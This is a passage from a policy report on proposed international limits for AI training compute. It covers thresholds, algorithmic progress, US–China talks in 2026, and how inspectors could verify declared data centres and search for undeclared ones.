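At this speed, the chips take about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues get much shorter times because they assume the chips use 8-bit numbers and reach half of their rated speed.

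| Number format and share of rated speed | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 40 percent | 18 days | 5 years |
| 8-bit, 40 percent | 9 days | 2.5 years |
| 8-bit, 50 percent | 7.3 days | 2 years |

In all three cases, the owner of a small cluster could secretly pass the lower threshold within weeks but would need years to pass the upper one. This is intentional, and it works as long as each cluster stays separate.

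Ten such clusters, which would have cost about $5 million, could reach 10²⁴ operations in about six months at the slowest rate in the table, if they could work together efficiently. The draft forbids linking them, but Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a finding by Google DeepMind that developers can train a model across separate groups of chips with about a hundredth of the usual data traffic. MIRI acknowledges that clusters of 16 H100s are probably too small to monitor reliably.

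### Why set a limit at all?

Supporters of capacity limits want to act before a dangerous model exists. Regulators can estimate the computing needed for a training run before it starts, but can test the model's abilities only after training. If a dangerous model already existed, they would also have to control everyone who ran it. Waiting also makes monitoring harder, because companies install more chips every month and governments may start building secret data centres.

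How much a government should give up for such limits depends on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperforms people at every task. The worry is therefore common among people who know the technology well, though their opinions can't settle the question because nobody has a record of predicting such events.

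An agreement could also help companies that would prefer to slow down but fear their competitors wouldn't. Keep the Future Human adds that a ban in one country does little good because developers can move. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

### Better algorithms

The most serious technical objection is that developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a job that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take only 10²². The cluster of 16 H100s, which would need five years to do that job today, could then finish it in 18 days.

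A fixed limit would therefore become looser every year. After five years, a model trained with 10²⁷ operations would be as capable as one that needed about 240 times as many operations at the start. MIRI thinks recent progress has been even faster.

Aguirre would let the international agency lower the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering it whenever a model matches earlier performance with less computing, which would give the agency a measurable reason to act. But inspectors would then have to find smaller clusters. To keep the same margin, Scher and colleagues would have to cut their 16-chip threshold to about five chips after one year and fewer than two after two years, and soon afterwards inspectors would be looking for single chips.

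Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it, and they would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. They accept that banning research is normally a bad idea. This part of their plan most resembles the Biological Weapons Convention, because a better algorithm can be a few pages of mathematics, which gives inspectors nothing to count. Without a research ban, however, a limit on computing would probably gain years rather than the decades they want.

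### Lost benefits, cheating and power

How much the world would lose under a limit depends mostly on where it is set. Only organisations with enormous clusters can do a training run of 10²⁷ operations, but many more can do one of 10²⁴. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that customers can already rent enough chips for a 10²⁴ run from ordinary cloud companies. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer could finish one in less than three days.

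Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up useful technology, hurt financial markets and end the United States' lead. They would allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, and people would keep today's models. These allowances would reduce the losses, but a halt lasting decades could still delay medical discoveries that more general systems might have helped make. Anyone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely would reasonably conclude that the agreement gives up too much.

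Rivals could also cheat, secretly or openly. A secret project would need chips that inspectors hadn't found. An open breach could be faster. If a country with a million H100s in declared data centres expelled the inspectors, those chips could perform 10²⁷ operations in about 15 days at 40 percent of their 8-bit speed, assuming they could work as one cluster. Building a dangerous system would take longer, because developers would also have to run experiments and some attempts would fail. Still, other countries might have only weeks to respond, whereas the Iran deal was meant to give them a year.

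Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could extend the warning time to a decade or more, but they doubt that governments would agree to it. They rely instead on quick detection and a credible threat of sanctions or, in the last resort, sabotage or force. The nuclear record is only partly encouraging. The treaty did a lot of good even though India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs outside it and North Korea left it, but an agreement against superintelligence would fail if even one country built it.

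Whoever runs a system of limits on computing capacity would have great power. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China are initially the only members of the executive council, and each has a veto. Britain or India would have to accept limits it had no vote on. Governments would also have to keep track of AI researchers, a power that an authoritarian government could easily abuse.

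Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave decisions about it to one to ten people. This is a good argument if superintelligence is likely soon. If it isn't, the agreement would create a powerful surveillance system to prevent something that wasn't about to happen. Adding more countries to the council would help with the second problem but would slow urgent decisions.

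### Where the politics stands

No government has endorsed any of these limits, and Scher and colleagues say the political will doesn't exist yet. Outside government, tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed in July 2026. Such letters can show politicians that a limit has supporters, but they can't make any country accept one.

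The United States and China have so far discussed AI accidents but not limits. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump also said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", arguing that it was at least a year ahead and that China wanted to stop its progress.

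Shortly before the two men met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that officials would use the talks to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. VOA reported that the emergency mechanism the two sides had discussed in September wasn't working yet.

The meeting on 19 November lasted about an hour and produced no major breakthrough. According to the Chinese account reported in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the two sides promised more cooperation on AI and agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship. The Chinese state media outlet Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi said the countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control.

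Neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese account mentioned AI chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, which was published before the White House released its own account. In a television interview that week, Trump suggested that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist. China's commerce ministry had meanwhile threatened to retaliate against the new American rule on renting chips.

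Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A working channel for communicating about AI incidents would be a modest result, but arms control has started this way before. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they agreed on their first limits on strategic missiles.

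## Checking declared data centres

A limit on AI training would need inspectors. They would start from an operator's declaration of how many chips a data centre has and what jobs those chips ran. They would then count the chips, confirm that the chips stay in place, account for their working time, and check that they did the declared work. Counting could begin with today's tools, but the later steps depend largely on equipment that nobody has finished building.

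### Three frameworks

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper without formal peer review, list four claims that inspectors have to test:

- The chips really did the declared work.
- That work followed the rules.
- Declared data centres did no other large jobs.
- No undeclared data centres exist.

A cheat needs to get past only one of these tests. If inspectors would catch 90 percent of false logs but only 20 percent of hidden data centres, a clever cheat would hide a data centre, and the whole system would have only about a 20 percent chance of catching it.

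Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. In principle, countries could test all four claims with any single layer, so they would still have some evidence if one failed. The layers are meant to catch jobs that use thousands of chips for months, and they could miss smaller ones.

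In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) emphasise that access can often replace technology, so a country that lets inspectors walk around its data centres needs less sophisticated monitoring equipment. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that armies and spy agencies will use AI for secret work. One of their schemes involves installing purpose-built checking devices in data centres and building a separate data centre, verified by both sides, to analyse sensitive evidence.

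### Counting the chips and keeping them in place

Inspectors look for missing chips because those chips may be in use somewhere else. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 H100 chips. Inspectors could check every serial number or only a random sample. If 300 of the chips were missing, a sample of 100 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 100 were missing, inspectors would need to check about 300 to have the same chance.

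Sampling can't reveal extra chips that the operator never listed. To find those, inspectors need to compare the building with its plans, ideally during construction, when hidden rooms are easier to spot. An operator could also copy a serial number onto another chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026), a review of 20 mechanisms, mentions identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences, but this needs more research.

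Between visits, inspectors would rely on seals that show whether someone has opened a server, and on cameras whose recordings they check on site, as nuclear inspectors do. AI servers often break, which makes this harder. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites failure rates that imply about 144 unexpected hardware failures a month in a cluster of 10,000 chips. Engineers would have to open servers to fix some of these, so a broken seal would often have an innocent explanation, and inspectors would need to check it against repair records and video.

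A chip can also help prove where it is. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not nearer. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

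This method works only if the key stays in the chip. Someone who extracted it could put it in an ordinary computer near the server and send the chip abroad. Scher and Thiergart therefore think chips probably need better security first, whereas Ansari rates the software version as near-term. The two views are compatible if the method is mainly for catching smugglers, who are less likely than a government to have a laboratory that can extract keys.

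### Accounting for the chips' time

Even if all 10,000 chips are present, some may be doing forbidden work. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, they can perform about 10²⁵ operations in 30 days:

10,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 2.592 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁵

Suppose the operator's log accounts for only 70 percent of this, or about 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The 30 percent gap could hide about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is as much as 3,000 of the chips could do in a month and three times the size at which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban a training run.

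The operator may say that those 3,000 chips were idle, which a power meter can test. At the 690 H100s per megawatt used earlier, the whole cluster needs about 14.5 megawatts at full power, and 3,000 chips account for 4.3 megawatts of that. If the chips were idle, power use should have been noticeably lower, though not by the full 4.3 megawatts, because idle chips still use some electricity.

It is harder to tell a slow declared job from a fast one with hidden work running beside it. The 40 percent efficiency figure is an assumption, and real efficiency varies a lot between jobs. The table shows how much hidden work could be consistent with the same log if the chips ran at a different speed.

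| Share of peak speed the chips really reach | Share of the month the declared work takes | What the chips could do in the remaining time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 93% | 0.5 × 10²⁴ operations |
| 40% | 70% | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 50% | 56% | 5.6 × 10²⁴ |

Baker and colleagues suggest assuming a high but achievable efficiency, so that a skilled cheat gains nothing by working faster than inspectors expect. Honest operators with slower software would then take longer than expected, leaving time that seems unexplained. Inspectors could help them speed up their software, but this might give a rival useful engineering knowledge.

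Another method is to estimate the number of operations from the electricity used. This is also imprecise, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the temperature and how often the chip fetches data from memory. Chips also repeat some calculations during training to avoid storing the results, so they do more arithmetic than the model needs. A third method is to compare the detailed pattern of power use with the pattern that the declared job should produce, but nobody knows how easily a cheat could imitate the expected pattern.

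Small gaps add up because a developer can save a half-trained model and continue training it the next month. Inspectors must account for about 90 percent of this site's capacity to keep hidden work below 10²⁴ operations over one month, and more than 99 percent to keep it below that total over a year. Baker and colleagues accept that outside sensors are best suited to agreements that can tolerate fairly large errors, but a limit of 10²⁴ operations can't tolerate such errors at a site this big.

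An agreement could avoid some of this accounting by making large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry short answers to users, but not the huge updates that chips normally exchange during training. Scher and Thiergart consider this especially promising. Ansari is more doubtful, because start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. The limits would slow cheating, but how much depends on how well these training methods work for the largest models.

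### Re-running samples of the work

An operator could spend a month training a forbidden model and declare a month of harmless training instead, and the log would still add up. To catch this, inspectors can repeat part of the declared job.

During training, developers regularly save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Inspectors pick a checkpoint at random, run the declared code on the declared data, and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint. For a finished model, they repeat a sample of users' requests and compare the answers with the originals. Re-running 1 percent of the month's work in the example would take about 10²³ operations, which 100 H100s could do in a month.

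Samples can be small because the chance of catching a lie depends on the number of checks, not on the total number of records. If 0.1 percent of records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one, according to Cankaya and colleagues.

An operator could try to fake a job that passes the test. For example, the "training" code might copy in finished weights hidden in the data. Re-running it would give the right result, even though no training took place. Baker and colleagues describe several defences. Inspectors can examine the code, require a random data order that the operator didn't choose, and check that each checkpoint fits the latest data especially well. Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments. Requiring a random order also doesn't work when the model generates its own data during training, as in some kinds of reinforcement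 learning.

Honest results don't always match exactly when a computation is rerun, because chips can round numbers slightly differently each time. If inspectors accept small differences, a cheat has some room to hide things in them. This problem may be getting easier to solve. Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, has published software that gives identical results each time, supposedly with little loss of speed.

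### Recording a cluster's outside traffic

Inspectors also need to know that the operator hasn't swapped the records since the work was done. The June 2026 design by Cankaya and colleagues would create a tamper-proof record of everything that enters or leaves a cluster by cable. It works as follows:

1. All outside cables pass through a gateway device.
2. The device overwrites parts of each data packet where the operator could hide a message, such as unused fields, and sends packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry a message.
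3. It computes a hash of the contents, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the data.
4. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data.
5. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes. The operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the work and checks that it produces the same hashes.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Optical splitters, simple parts that divide a beam of light, give each side a copy of what the device sends, so both can check it. Both sides jointly generate the random numbers used to overwrite packets, so neither can hide a code in them.

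Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce at most 200 petabytes of hashes a year and 1,260 petabytes of data for the operator to keep. Hard drives for the operator's data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the data centre's cost. Better data management could make this much cheaper.

The device has not been built yet. Most of its parts are on sale, and stock exchanges and armies use similar equipment, but the researchers have only run a software simulation, at about 39 megabits per second. A typical data-centre link is about 2,500 times faster. The researchers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

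The design also has a serious leak, because small differences in a model's answers could carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token (a word or part of a word). A cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that gives identical results every time would largely close the leak. But the device monitors only cables, and someone could carry a terabyte out on a pocket-sized drive, so the building would still need guards and searches.

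### Protecting trade and military secrets

A model's weights may be worth billions of dollars, so operators will refuse inspections that could expose the weights. The usual solution is to let sensitive data into a secure place and let almost nothing out. In the "trusted cluster" that Baker and colleagues describe, the inspectors supply and guard the computers, and the operator controls the room around them. The operator blocks radio signals, searches people as they leave, and allows out only a short result such as "pass" or "fail".

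Confidential computing is meant to do something similar inside a chip. Both sides encrypt their data, and the chip decrypts it only for a program that both have approved. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The partners cooperated to test a model's safety, which is much easier than checking a rival government.

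Sensors could also be used for spying. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues recommend simple, open designs and letting the operator take some of the devices apart before installation. Inspectors would read the data on site, accompanied by the operator's staff. Hashes reveal very little, although inspectors might work out a very short message by hashing every likely phrase and comparing the results. Hashing longer pieces of text prevents this.

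Military work is harder to protect because even the type of job may be secret. A government could move weapons simulations to ordinary processors outside the agreement, or keep inspected AI clusters away from military bases. But some armed forces will want to use AI for secret work, and they would have to trust the secure facility. Declaring locations could also help an enemy choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

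### What the hardware has to prove first

Checks inside the chip would be the most precise, since a chip has direct access to the code and data it processes. But both governments would need proof that the chip matches its published design, starts only with approved software and protects its secret key even when its owner attacks it. Current chips fall well short of this. Baker and colleagues cite 55 weaknesses in Intel and AMD security features that became public in 2024, and a graduate student who used a laptop to break an Intel security module. Ansari adds that the H100's protections weren't designed to stop an owner from physically attacking the chip, and that its confidential computing covers only one chip at a time.

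Ansari argues that security may not need to be perfect as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find, because even a government couldn't afford to open and alter thousands of chips one by one. A back door that a factory builds into every chip is more dangerous, because the chips would all look the same. To find one, inspectors would have to strip some chips layer by layer and compare them with the design.

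Separate devices avoid part of this problem because engineers can make them simple and add them to existing data centres. However, monitoring all the traffic between chips with these devices would require changes to the networking hardware around the chips.

### What works now

According to all the frameworks, inspectors could count chips today, but the frameworks differ on how much this would let them verify. Scher and Thiergart think countries could probably verify many agreements, even at short notice, if they allowed enough access. Harack and colleagues say countries cannot verify rules about what data centres compute today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues fall between these views. They think whistleblowers and interviews could give some assurance fairly soon, but cheats could probably get around the technical layers of verification until research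 improves them.

Much of the disagreement is about how much access governments would allow. Harack and colleagues assume that states will protect their secrets, so their approach needs technology that doesn't exist yet. Scher and Thiergart's optimism would be more reasonable if two governments were frightened enough to let foreign inspectors read their code.

| Tool | What exists | What is still missing |
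|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Inspectors can do it by hand | Identifiers that a state can't fake |
| Location by signal delay | A workable software method | Keys that a state can't extract |
| Recognising training from power and network use | 95 percent accuracy with cooperative users | Tests against deliberate disguise |
| Re-running samples | Limited experiments | A method proven against new kinds of fake |
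| Recording outside traffic | The main parts and a slow simulation | A working device |
| Counting operations inside the chip | Performance counters on the H100 | A counter that the owner can't alter |

Ansari found that the tools a treaty most needs are generally the least ready. He cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of add-on security processor in under two years and fit it to existing chips. If they are right, governments could save years by not waiting for new chips.

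### What a regime would cost

The cost depends mostly on whether existing chips can stay in use. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and there are many more chips to replace now. At the same price, the 10,000 chips in the example cost $300 million. A hundred more for re-running samples would cost $3 million, and storing a year of outside traffic would cost about €2 million. Together these are roughly 2 percent of the price of the 10,000 chips. This excludes sensors, guards, inspectors and the secure building. Sensors could be expensive if every chip needs one.

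Research has been cheap by comparison. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 and another $2 million to $10 million expected in 2025 for hardware that could help with verification.

### Should simple inspections start now?

The best reason to start is that an early count gives later inspectors a baseline. Inspectors would also discover problems that nobody can predict on paper, such as how to seal a server that keeps breaking. They could also begin interviewing staff. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, so a large secret project would have many possible witnesses. Baker and colleagues suggest sending employees to the inspectors' office regularly, so that a visit doesn't identify anyone as a whistleblower. Interviews may yield less evidence as AI takes over more of the work.

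The main objection to inspections is that all 10,000 chips could be present, sealed and on camera while they train a forbidden model. Politicians might also point to successful inspections as proof that the other side was complying, and lose interest in paying for better tools. Visits take a lot of labour and give foreign officials a chance to spy. Inspectors would have to cover many sites because, according to Scher and Thiergart, clusters of around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run.

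These are good reasons not to base a training limit on chip counts alone, but they do little to weaken the case for counting chips. Two governments could agree now to declare their largest data centres and let each other check the number of chips, without making any commitments about training. They could then use one or two of those sites to test power sensors, re-running and the traffic recorder. Baker and colleagues recommend following such pilots with attacks by expert hackers, and manufacturing the equipment in large numbers only after that.

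## Finding data centres that were not declared

An operator can declare 10,000 chips, show inspectors every one of them and still have another 10,000 in a building that isn't on the list. Inspectors can check that a declaration is accurate by visiting the addresses on it, but to check that it is complete they have to show that no other site exists, which they can't prove however many empty buildings they find. A single hidden data centre, by contrast, is enough to prove that a state cheated. Harack and colleagues count this uneven burden of proof among the main challenges of verifying an AI agreement.

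Koopmanschap and Barten split enforcement into three jobs: making sure new chips go only to monitored sites, stopping those sites from breaking the rules, and finding chips that are elsewhere. They compared eight sets of proposals and found that most of the attention goes to monitored sites. Yet they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls. The search would be easier if governments also tracked new chips from the factory, because inspectors would then only have to look for chips hidden before the agreement began.

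### Subtracting known chips from production

Production figures can put a rough upper limit on how much is hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten start from 20.2 million H100-equivalents, of which 15.7 million have a known owner. They expect that investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million too, leaving about a million. Assuming that company and customs records account for three-quarters of the remainder, the sum is:

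(20.2 − 15.7) × 0.25 ≈ 1.1 million

A single cluster of all 1.1 million untraced chips could perform 10²⁷ operations in about two weeks at 40 percent of its 8-bit speed. But its equipment would need between 0.9 and 1.6 gigawatts of power, as much as the largest data centres in the world, so it would be very hard to hide. The 1.1 million figure is therefore more useful as an upper limit on the total number of chips at all hidden sites.

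The limit is also quite uncertain. If chip makers produced 10 percent more than the estimate, and nobody could trace the extra chips, the limit would rise to 3.1 million. It assumes that chips with a known owner are where the owner says they are. A government could hide chips that its own companies bought openly, and each 1 percent of the 15.7 million that inspectors failed to find would add 157,000 to the total.

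The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, made a separate estimate for *Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control AI together. The estimate assumes a skilled Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal. A passage quoted in the discussion of the group's *Additional research for Plan A* (2026) gives an 80 percent interval of 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute for what China could obtain without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone finds the chips later.

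If that median lies inside the interval, the scenario's world has more than 100 million H100-equivalents, several times today's total. The hidden share is then much smaller than the roughly 5 percent in the example above, partly because the scenario assumes that the American government does its job well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, explains that most chips are in enormous data centres and that customer records should lead to most of the others. The project's members disagreed about hidden projects while writing and say they are still very uncertain.

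Trade records can show that diversion happens, but so far they have revealed little of it. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, enough for roughly 450 H100s at $30,000 each. By comparison, smugglers may have taken more than 100,000 chips to China in 2024 alone. Baker and colleagues point out that data centres need specialised equipment besides chips, so records from the suppliers of that equipment could help.

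### What satellites can see

Satellites can observe a country without its permission, so they are a natural place to start a search. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. Smaller sites are much harder to detect.

Cooling equipment can help reveal an undeclared data centre. A 10-megawatt site can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers next to a small building is suspicious. Data centres that use less power are harder to identify this way because they can use the same cooling equipment as ordinary businesses.

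| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | What else looks or behaves like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Other data centres, cryptocurrency mines, some factories |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of American businesses |

The conversion from megawatts to chips is approximate. Using the earlier figures for counting capacity, 10 megawatts of equipment power runs about 6,900 H100s, or enough GB200s to match 12,000 H100s. Because cooling depends on heat, each more efficient generation of chips allows more compute to fit below the visible size. Negotiators would do better to state the detection limit in megawatts and recalculate the equivalent compute each year.

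Whether a 10-megawatt limit is good enough depends on what the agreement bans. At 40 percent of their 8-bit speed, 10,000 H100s take four years to perform 10²⁷ operations, so satellites could usefully support a ban at that level. The same chips reach 10²⁵ operations in 15 days. They reach 10²⁴, the strictest of the proposed limits, in 35 hours, so satellites can't enforce a ban that strict.

Even the 10²⁷ ban is uncertain if data centres are deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. The largest of these could perform 10²⁷ operations in about five months.

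Scher and Thiergart think people using satellite images are unlikely to be able to tell AI data centres from other kinds, and may confuse data centres with other industrial buildings. Infrared images can help to show whether a site is running, since a busy data centre may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day. SatVu, which sells such images, says it can record activity day and night at a resolution of 3.5 metres, according to DataCentreNews UK. That should be enough to see a large building's cooling equipment warm up, but it is a seller's claim about sites whose location is already known, and searching a whole country is harder.

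Even so, images are a valuable check on what companies and officials announce. The Federation of American Scientists compared images with announcements for Khazna's data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and found inconsistencies. The IAEA already uses satellite images to check what governments tell it and to plan its visits, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024).

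### The test behind the 10-megawatt figure

The main direct test of the 10-megawatt limit used a program for recognising data centres that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts). As Koopmanschap and Barten argue, this fits the evidence on cooling. But the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Four small sites are also very few to generalise from.

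The perfect score on large sites is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many large sites there were. If there were ten, a program that usually misses a quarter of large sites would have about a 6 percent chance of finding them all (0.75¹⁰). If there were a hundred, the chance would be almost zero. They also don't give a false-alarm rate, which matters because a program that labelled every large building a data centre would get a perfect score on the large sites but be useless for a search.

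Scoring the program also required test sites that were already known to be data centres, so the result can't show how well the program would find one that a government was hiding.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure depends on a single piece of open research, which shows that sites of that size can be detected but does not show that smaller ones cannot. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also say that nobody has studied active concealment enough. Their analysis leaves out consumer graphics chips, legal and commercial obstacles, how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, and what governments should do after finding a violation.

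So the figure is best treated as a reasonable estimate of what outsiders can do today. A government should test more sites, particularly those between 1 and 20 megawatts, before signing a treaty that depends on the figure.

### Electricity records and nearby sensors

Most businesses use much less electricity at night, while a data centre's consumption is high and nearly constant. An investigator with access to a utility's records could look for steady, high consumption. At 10 megawatts, there are few enough candidates to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres of that size worldwide, probably an undercount. But cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run day and night. The United States had 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 megawatts.

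At 1 megawatt, a data centre's electricity records can look like those of a cold-storage warehouse or telephone exchange. At 0.1 megawatts, the records are almost useless by themselves. Inspectors also need utilities to cooperate, and utilities in a suspected country may not.

Aircraft and drones can take much sharper pictures than satellites, and from the side, but they need permission to fly over the site and can photograph only the outside of the building. Monitoring a site's internet traffic is of limited use because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the cluster. Instruments that detect vibration, noise or electromagnetic signals could help confirm that an underground site is operating, but they have to be close to it, so they can't be used to search a whole country.

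### Searching 100,000 buildings

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when hidden data centres are rare. Suppose a country has 100,000 buildings large enough to examine, and 20 of them are undeclared data centres. A program that recognises 95 percent of data centres in satellite images and wrongly flags 1 percent of other buildings would find 19 of the 20. It would also flag about 1,000 other buildings, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms would be real.

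Suppose electricity records identify 80 percent of data centres and wrongly flag 2 percent of other buildings, and that the two methods make their mistakes independently. Inspectors can choose to visit only the buildings that both methods flag, or all the buildings that either one flags.

| Buildings to visit | Data centres found, out of 20 | False alarms | Share of visits that find one |
|---|---|---|---|
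| Flagged in satellite images | 19 | 1,000 | 1.9% |
| Flagged by both methods | 15 | 20 | 43% |
| Flagged by either method | 20 | 2,980 | 0.7% |

Requiring both signals cuts the number of visits from about 1,020 to 35, but inspectors would miss five data centres instead of the one they would miss using images alone. They would find nearly all the data centres if they visited every site that either method flags, but this would take 3,000 visits, about as many as the verification activities the IAEA carries out worldwide in a year.

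In practice, the two methods' mistakes are only partly independent. Both could wrongly flag a cold-storage warehouse, which has a lot of cooling and a steady demand for power. If a fifth of the 1,000 buildings wrongly flagged in the images also had a steady load, inspectors would face 200 false alarms instead of 20. A state that hides a site from satellites will probably try to disguise its electricity records too. Evidence from people is more valuable because it fails for different reasons, and a well-informed employee could tell inspectors which of the 35 buildings to visit.

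### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert projects. He proposes secure and anonymous channels, large rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. He models the rewards on a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement would need another source of money for rewards, because a government hiding a data centre would not be paying fines to fund them.

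A project with more staff is much more likely to be exposed. If each employee had a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 200 staff would have an 87 percent chance of being exposed that year, and one with 20 staff would have an 18 percent chance. The 1 percent is invented, and the true figure could be far lower in a police state, as the long secrecy of the huge Soviet biological weapons programme suggests.

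Intelligence agencies could look for researchers as well as buildings, since so few people can advance frontier AI that agencies could notice where they go to work. Scher suggests that agencies could also follow payments for chips and read scientific publications, as the IAEA does for nuclear research. Inspectors could interview researchers, with an official from the researchers' own country present to prevent abuse. Scher also suggests using lie detectors, but the scientific evidence for screening people with them is weak. He thinks even an unreliable result could prompt further investigation, though it could just as easily direct suspicion at honest people.

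None of these methods would reliably find the smallest clusters. Scher cites research on the algorithmic improvements in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. He knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size in the world. However, many ideas have to be tested again at a larger scale, which makes a project easier to notice.

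Missing a small cluster is less serious if the cluster would take a long time to produce anything dangerous. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a country with 1.5 percent of the world's compute would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate depends on how quickly algorithms improve and whether the hidden project can learn from published research. If a university-sized machine could ever train a dangerous model, finding 98.5 percent of the world's chips would no longer be reassuring.

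### Why states hesitate to demand an inspection

Images, records and tips can point to a building, but usually someone has to go inside to confirm whether it is an undeclared data centre. In a challenge inspection, one state demands that inspectors visit a site in another state at short notice, even if the site was never declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand this at any facility in any other member state, which cannot refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever requested such an inspection.

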